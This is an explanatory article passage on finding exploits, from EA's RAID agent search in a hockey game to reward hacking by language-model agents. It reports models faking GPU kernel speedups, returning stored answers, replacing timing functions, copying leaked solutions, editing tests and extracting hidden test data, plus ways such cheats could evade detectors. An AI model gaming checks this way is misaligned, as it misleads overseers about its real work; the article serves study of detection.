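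The rule stays the same while each agent trains. Some earlier methods train several agents in parallel and keep revising their measure of how much the agents differ, which can make training unstable. RAID avoids this by training one agent after another, but each additional strategy a tester wants to find makes the search longer.

### What RAID found

The researchers ran RAID twice on a single PC with a high-end gaming graphics card.

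| | Standard training | RAID, short run | RAID, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Time | 16 to 152 minutes each | 14 hours in total | 48 hours in total |
| Strategies found | 2 | 10 | 19 |

In its first ten rounds, each RAID run found both of the shots from standard training and eight more. All of the long run's first ten agents met the cut-off of scoring at least 10 per cent of the time, but only six of the next nine and three of the last eleven did. The short run took 84 minutes for each strategy it found and the long run about two and a half hours, so stopping early suits a studio that wants quick results. The short run also took only 14 hours in total, so it can run overnight between one day's changes to the game and the next.

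When the researchers first tried RAID and showed the results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The exploits were still in the game because the researchers were using an outdated version. EA won't disclose which six, to avoid helping players use them.

This is good evidence that RAID can find real exploits. It is weaker evidence that RAID could replace human testers, because Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many exploits the testers had found in total, so RAID's six could be most of them or a small fraction. The researchers also don't report any exploit that the testers had missed.

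### Telling an exploit from a good shot

RAID produces a list of ways to score often, but the designers may have intended some of them, so a person still has to watch each one and decide whether it is an exploit. Reviewing ten candidates is quick compared with reviewing the thousands of false alarms an automatic detector can raise.

Fuchs and colleagues write that exploits are "hard to define before first seeing them". Some of their agents unexpectedly learned to score without taking a shot, and their program missed these goals because it recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck. The researchers now use the puck's last position before the goal in such cases. A designer who listed forbidden shots in advance would have missed these goals too.

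A studio can still set a general standard for judging exploits. Players of Bungie's shooting game Marathon gained extra speed by sliding into certain ability animations and cancelling them. PC Gamer's *Bungie patches Marathon's slide cancel movement tech, says no movement freaks allowed* reports that Bungie removed the trick because rapid movement must always involve a trade-off, such as using up an ability or taking a greater risk. Bungie said it would judge future movement exploits the same way. This standard helps people judge a trick, but somebody has to find the trick first.

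### What the search misses

The two-metre rule applies only to the end of an attack. RAID did find some variety in the build-up, since two agents shot from almost the same spot but approached it from opposite sides, one for a backhand and the other for a snapshot. But if two feints both set up a backhand from that spot, and only one exploits a fault in the goalkeeper, RAID may find the fair one first. Later agents would then earn nothing for the exploit, and the testers might never see it.

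The rule can also fail to exclude a strategy. One agent learned to shoot from either of two places, depending on where it started. RAID recorded only the average position, and about a third of the shots were taken from outside the two-metre circle around it, so later agents could still earn reward for shooting from those spots. In an extreme case, if an agent shot equally often from two places five metres apart, the average would be 2.5 metres from each and the circle would cover neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters instead of averaging them.

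The agent can't find some other exploits. There is only one attacker, so it can't discover a pass that leaves the goalkeeper out of position. The limits on its reactions also rule out any exploit that requires faster-than-human reactions.

Chance also affects which strategies RAID finds. Its two runs found mostly similar strategies, but each found at least one that the other didn't. This makes it hard to tell whether a patch has worked. Suppose RAID finds a certain exploit in 80 per cent of runs, and half of all patches succeed. If a developer patches the exploit and the next run doesn't find it, there is still a one-in-six chance that the exploit works. If a second run doesn't find it either, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, but that run takes another 14 hours.

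Running the old agent against the new goalkeeper doesn't reliably show whether the patch worked, because the agent learned to beat the old goalkeeper's exact behaviour. A slight change can make it miss even if the weakness is still there. Fuchs and colleagues therefore rely on human testers to imitate the old strategy and check that it fails. A developer might also reverse RAID's rule and reward a new agent only for the patched shot, which would focus the search on that shot, but the researchers didn't try this.

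### When a patch opens a new hole

Fixing one glitch can expose another. In the original version of The Wind Waker, another Zelda game, players can get outside a dungeon's walls and land on an invisible treasure chest, but the song that should then load the rest of the level crashes the game. The Switch 2 version no longer has the crash, which had been blocking the shortcut. GamesRadar+'s *Wind Waker on Nintendo Switch 2 made two tiny changes* reports that this and another small change opened up major new possibilities for speedrunners.

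Larger repairs add new code, which has its own faults. For the Switch 2 remake of Ocarina of Time, Nintendo rebuilt the world with new collision shapes. These closed the narrow gaps between walls that players had used to skip ahead, and stopped players from climbing a drawbridge's chains to collect unlimited money. But players found new glitches less than a day after release, according to *Ocarina of Time's Remake Gets Rid Of Iconic Glitches & Exploits*.

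An earlier remake, for the Nintendo 3DS, had also removed many of the original's glitches. Game Informer (2014) gives the fastest verified run of that version as 39 minutes 6 seconds, compared with 18 minutes 10 seconds for the original. The fixes more than doubled the time, but the 3DS run still skipped from an early boss straight to the credits.

Some exploits that appear after a patch existed before it. In the example of the three shots, an agent would start using the 70 per cent shot only after the developers had fixed the other two. A developer might then blame the patch for a weakness the goalkeeper had always had.

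Patches can also break legitimate moves. A draft update to Celeste broke the super wall jump, a move taught in the game. VICE reports that players noticed this in a public test version, so the developers could fix it before release. RAID looks for tactics that work too well, so it wouldn't reliably detect a legitimate move that had stopped working. Replaying clean runs after each patch would help detect broken moves, but only those used in the runs.

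Because of these risks, a studio may leave an exploit open but make it useless. In the shooting game Arc Raiders, players could shuffle through locked doors into rooms that needed a key. Virgil Watkins, the game's design director, explains in PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders' wall-breaking exploits took so long to fix* that such glitches come from the game's physics and networking code, which is "very risky to patch rapidly". His studio put flamethrowers in the rooms instead. Like the off-course penalty in Gran Turismo, this lets players take the shortcut but removes the benefit. The studio fixed a different exploit, which duplicated items, much faster because it could see the exact steps.

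The flamethrowers protected only the rooms that had them. Players later complained about places where others could get outside the map and shoot at people who couldn't shoot back. TechRadar's *Arc Raiders players are getting frustrated by the abundance of cheaters* describes an update that closed some of these places on one map, but players then reported that others were still open.

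## Language-model training: flagging solutions that come too easily

Finding and patching exploits one at a time, as EA does in NHL 26, requires a new search for each one. Speed might be an easier warning sign. Shortcuts save work, so an implausibly fast result may be a sign of one even when nobody knows what it is. Researchers have tried using speed this way with language models that write programs and solve maths problems.

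### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing such programs. For each task, the system started from an ordinary version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and tried to produce a faster kernel that gave the same answers.

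Sakana AI reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 times, but a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes a claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times, then reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found they were bogus. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check.

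In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised and said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and that it had since made its testing software more robust. Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported results for a newer system on 200 tasks from the same benchmark, KernelBench. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all the tasks, but only 1.49 times excluding those with exploitable flaws. Some cheating kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

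Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists some common tricks. In one, the model writes a kernel but never calls it. In another, the kernel runs very fast because it does nothing, and the evaluation code reads its output from memory that presumably still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation.

Agents were still finding such tricks in 2026. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes kernels that could return a stored answer after the first run and still pass the correctness checks. Implausible speedups made the researchers suspicious, but they responded by adding explicit rules against cheating to every agent's instructions.

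### The least time a program can take

A large speedup can be legitimate, so a tester needs to know the least time the hardware could take to do the work. Suppose that minimum is 0.05 milliseconds and the PyTorch version takes 10. A kernel that is 100 times faster takes 0.1 milliseconds, which is possible. But if the minimum is 0.5 milliseconds and PyTorch takes 1, even a fivefold speedup is impossible, because the kernel would have to finish in 0.2 milliseconds.

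A GPU has to move data to and from memory and do arithmetic on it. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes ÷ bytes per second)

If a kernel has to move 1 gigabyte and the memory can transfer 2 terabytes a second, the kernel needs at least 0.5 milliseconds. A measured time of 0.05 milliseconds means the kernel skipped some of the work, the timing left some of it out, or somebody miscalculated the minimum.

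In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA present a benchmark of 235 kernel-writing problems built around this limit. Their example kernel moves about 126 megabytes and does 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in total. Moving the data at 8 terabytes a second would take only 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the kernel's minimum time. Across the benchmark, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch was barely correlated with how close it came to the hardware limit (the correlation was 0.10).

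*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses the minimum time to detect cheating. It flags any kernel that runs more than 10 per cent faster than that minimum, so in the 1-gigabyte example it would flag times below 0.45 milliseconds. The researchers chose this check because they couldn't list every possible trick in advance.

The estimate of the minimum assumes that the chip fetches each piece of data from memory only once. If the chip can't hold everything it needs to reuse, the true minimum is higher, and a cheating kernel can beat it without being flagged. The estimate can also be too high if it assumes 32-bit arithmetic, because a kernel can do the same arithmetic faster with 16-bit numbers. The researchers allowed this, so they used a 16-bit estimate for the check to avoid flagging honest kernels.

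A kernel can also beat the limit because the task is badly designed. In one KernelBench problem, the program multiplies two large tables of numbers, reduces each row of the result to its largest value, and then subtracts the row's average. Each row now holds only one value, which equals its own average, so the result is always zero, and the last step leaves it at zero. Language models often wrote kernels that skipped the multiplication and filled the output with zeros. These answers are correct for every input, and the researchers concede that this is arguably a valid optimisation. They dropped the problem from their tests because it wasn't the program they wanted. A time limit can help identify kernels that skip the expected work, but someone still has to decide whether that work was necessary.

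### Cheats that stay above the minimum

A kernel that cheats but takes longer than the minimum passes the test. The scoring rule in SOL-ExecBench shows how much this matters. If *b* is the time of a good existing kernel, *m* the minimum and *t* the time of the new kernel, then

score = (*b* − *m*) ÷ ((*t* − *m*) + (*b* − *m*))

A kernel that matches the existing one scores 0.5, and one that reaches the minimum scores 1. The table shows examples with *b* = 100 and *m* = 50, in any unit of time.

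| Kernel | Time | Score | Faster than the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing kernel | 100 | 0.5 | No |
| Honest improvement | 80 | 0.63 | No |
| Cheat that skips part of the work | 55 | 0.91 | No |
| Cheat that returns a stored answer | 5 | 10 | Yes |

The formula assumes that no kernel runs in less than the minimum time, and the last row shows what happens if one does. An agent trained on the formula alone would learn to return stored answers. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any time below the minimum as a signal to inspect the kernel for cheating and recheck their estimate. But this check misses the third kernel, which still beats the honest one. An agent could also add a delay to the fourth kernel so that it takes exactly 50, and get the top legitimate score of 1.

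The benchmark's other defences don't use the minimum. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions (14.5 per cent of the total) using checks during the run and a language model that read the code. The most common trick, in 259 submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required, then convert the result back. This might double a kernel's speed, but would still leave many kernels well above the minimum. In another 134, the agent had replaced functions such as the one that reports the elapsed time. A further 100 hid work in a part of the GPU's schedule that the clock didn't cover. These kernels may do all the work, but their measured times are meaningless.

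Several of the defences each block one particular shortcut. To stop kernels from returning stored answers, the testing software makes new copies of the inputs before each timed run and shifts their addresses in memory, so a kernel can't recognise an input by its location. It also checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. New exploits still turn up, so a person reviews any kernel before it becomes the new standard for comparison. *CANN Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark for another type of AI chip, gives credit for speed only if it observes the submitted kernel running on the chip.

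### The same check in a game

A minimum time is a simple check that works in both games and AI training, as the speedrun ruiner's author hoped such tools would. In a game, it is the distance to the finish divided by the player's top speed. If the intended route is 480 metres long and the top speed is 12 metres a second, nobody can run it in less than 40 seconds. A straight line to the finish, through walls and over cliffs, might be 240 metres and would take at least 20 seconds.

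| Run | Time | Limit of 40 seconds (intended route) | Limit of 20 seconds (straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch straight to the finish | 2 seconds | Flagged | Flagged |
| Through a wall | 25 seconds | Flagged | Missed |
| Fair side road, 420 metres | 35 seconds | Wrongly flagged | Allowed |
| Through a wall, then a wait | 41 seconds | Missed | Missed |

The straight-line limit never penalises a fair route, but it catches only the most extreme glitches. The stricter limit catches more, but it wrongly flags the side road. The designer would have to know the shortest fair route to set that limit correctly. The designer also needs the true top speed, because a limit based on Mario's running speed would flag anyone who used a cannon or the flying cap.

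The last row matters most in training. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, the 100-step glitch returned 0.366 and the 500-step intended route 0.0066. Suppose the designer gives no reward for finishing before step 400. Like throttling, this rule slows the shortcut without closing it, because an agent can still take the glitch, wait beside the finish line and cross it at step 400. The return is then 0.018, which is still 2.7 times the return from the intended route.

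### Measuring how soon a model knows the answer

Physics sets no known minimum time for solving a maths problem, so a language model that answers in seconds a question that takes a person an hour may have cheated or may simply be good at maths. Most current models first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and a developer can have a second model read it for signs of cheating. But the reasoning can look sensible even when the model got the answer from a leak, and a cheating model can write as much of it as an honest one, so its length doesn't show how much effort went into the answer.

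Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a method called TRACE, which measures how much of the reasoning the model needed. It works like this:

1. Take a response and cut its reasoning at several points, for example after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
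3. Record how often the answer earns the reward. For maths, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut. For programming, they took one program and usually counted the share of tests it passed.
4. Plot these pass rates against the percentage of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve. With evenly spaced cuts, this is roughly the average pass rate.

The table shows two invented responses.

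| Reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Response B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

Both responses end with the same pass rate. The model needed most of its reasoning to reach that rate in the first response, but in the second it could already answer after a fifth of its reasoning. The rest added almost nothing, which is suspicious if the problem is hard.

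Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average score before RL training. At that stage the model mostly solves the easiest problems, so its average reflects the effort that easy problems take. If a later response to a harder problem takes even less effort, and so scores higher, TRACE classifies it as cheating. With a starting average of 0.45, for example, TRACE would pass response A and flag response B.

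### Tests with planted loopholes

The researchers planted loopholes in maths and programming tasks and trained small Qwen2.5 models until the models exploited them. In one kind of loophole, the task contained the answer. The maths version disguised it as the problem's identification number, while the programming version included a solution and told the model not to cheat. In the other kind, the marking was faulty. The maths marker accepted any negative number, and the programming marker accepted any program containing the word "else".

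The researchers tested which responses depended on a leak by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. For the faulty markers, they marked the same responses again with the fault removed. They then compared TRACE with larger models that read the reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model for maths and a 32-billion-parameter one for programming. They report gains of over 65 per cent in maths and over 30 per cent in programming.

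The next table gives the detectors' F1 scores for picking out cheating responses by a model that had trained on tasks with leaked answers. The responses came from a mixture that included tasks without leaks.

| Task | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

TRACE's result in maths is excellent. In programming, it is far better than the alternative but still unreliable. If its precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.6 would mean that 40 per cent of its alarms were false and that it missed 40 per cent of the cheats.

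Reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal a shortcut, as it did with the faulty maths marker. Some models learned to work through a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Nearly all of their reasoning was honest, so the shortcut was easy to miss. TRACE caught these models because they gave a negative number wherever the researchers cut the reasoning short, and the marker accepted it every time.

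Real training sets are more likely to have loopholes in some tasks than in all of them. The researchers therefore leaked the answers to about a quarter of the maths problems and, in a separate test, gave half the problems a faulty marker. Once the models began to cheat, TRACE's F1 score quickly rose above 0.8 in both cases.

TRACE can also help a developer find the loophole. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It found that the problem numbers leaked the answers. When they instead grouped the responses by the verdict of the model that read the reasoning, the language model didn't find the leak. Once a developer knows about a leak like this, they can remove it and no longer need the detector for it. Wang and colleagues expect loopholes in real data to be subtler and harder to identify.

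Catching cheats that take some effort may require the other kind of monitor, the large model that reads the reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a short calculation, writing 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The models took longer to learn the trick but eventually earned nearly full reward. They tended to write out the calculation, so the large model could catch them. Developers have a reason to use both methods.

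### Easy problems look like cheating

The main weakness of TRACE is that it measures how easy an answer was for the model, and a leak is only one reason an answer might be easy. A model that isn't cheating can answer a simple sum before it writes any reasoning, or guess a multiple-choice answer from the options. Wang and colleagues observed that models relied less on their reasoning when trained on such questions, and they limit the method to tasks that need substantial reasoning.

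Excessive checking causes the same confusion. Suppose a model needs 600 words to solve a problem and then stops. With cuts at every 20 per cent, it passes only at the last one and scores 0.2. If it spends another 1,400 words checking its work, it has the answer after 30 per cent of the text, passes at four of the five cuts and scores 0.8, even though it solved the problem in the same way. RL training can encourage this kind of overthinking, which would push up a model's scores in general. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the rise on problems known to have no loopholes and adjusting the threshold, but they haven't tested this.

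The threshold also assumes that the model didn't use shortcuts before training. If it already used leaked answers then and averaged 0.9, response B in the example would pass. And the method can't judge a response that has no reasoning to cut. In the programming tests, the smallest model gave such responses when it exploited the faulty marker.

TRACE seems safer as a way to find loopholes, which a developer can then close, than as a penalty during training. Wang and colleagues expect that a model penalised for high TRACE scores would learn to cheat in a way that succeeds only after its full reasoning. They didn't run the experiment, but the prediction is plausible. The model would be like a game agent that takes the glitch and then waits at the finish line.

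### Closing leaks without a speed test

A developer who already knows where the answers are leaking doesn't need to measure effort. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a mix of office work, terminal commands and programming. In one set of tasks, CodeWorld, the agent must add a feature to existing software and gets a reward only if the result passes all the required tests.

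The software that the agents worked on sometimes contained the solution. Leftover copies of the project held finished versions of the missing code, and in other programming tasks the repair was in the project's saved history. Agents learned to look for these solutions and copy them. In one early run, they did so in 12.33 per cent of their CodeWorld attempts, and these attempts made up 42.84 per cent of those that earned a reward.

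Training in this system favours copying most strongly on hard tasks. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose six honest attempts fail and two copied ones pass. Each copied attempt gets 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each honest one gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Training then makes copying more likely and honest work less likely. Many CodeWorld tasks were hard enough for this to matter. When the researchers screened 3,122 of them, a model failed all eight attempts on 2,566.

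Zhang and colleagues removed the project histories that exposed repairs, along with the leftover copies. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before marking, so an agent couldn't earn a reward by changing the tests. These changes block the shortcuts however long an agent takes to use them, which is an advantage because copying isn't always quick. In one case, the agent found the code in a neighbouring folder and then had to fix errors before it would run. But the changes cover only the leaks the researchers had identified, and the paper doesn't give a rate of copying afterwards.

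Another problem in the same project allows a rough comparison between limiting an agent and closing a loophole. In the office tasks, a language model marked the work and was too lenient about badly written commands. One attempt earned full reward even though the software had rejected 90 of its commands. Such habits spread until the average reward collapsed. The researchers tried three repairs in turn, each time going back to an earlier saved version of the agent:

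| Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Deduct 0.1 for each badly written command | Performance was deteriorating again by step 146 |
| Also cut each attempt from 150 steps to 50 and halve the length of its responses | Reward collapsed again at step 187 |
| Also end the attempt with no reward at the first badly written command | Training stayed stable through step 270 |

The second repair limited how much the agent could do, and the fault came back. The third made the bad behaviour worthless. Each repair was added to the previous ones in a single sequence, so we can't tell from it what the third would have achieved alone.

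### How cheating distorts a measure of ability

Cheating also affects tests of finished models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a person takes to do it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

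In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some cases, the model extracted information about hidden tests or found hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

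| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. To see how this can happen, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheats. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheats count as failures, 40 per cent if the tester discards them and 70 per cent if they count as successes.

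Each method makes a questionable assumption. Counting cheats as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting them as successes treats finding a leaked answer as equal to doing the work. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

A minimum-time check based on the tasks' known human times would give only weak evidence of cheating, because a capable model can honestly finish a day's work much faster than a person. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.
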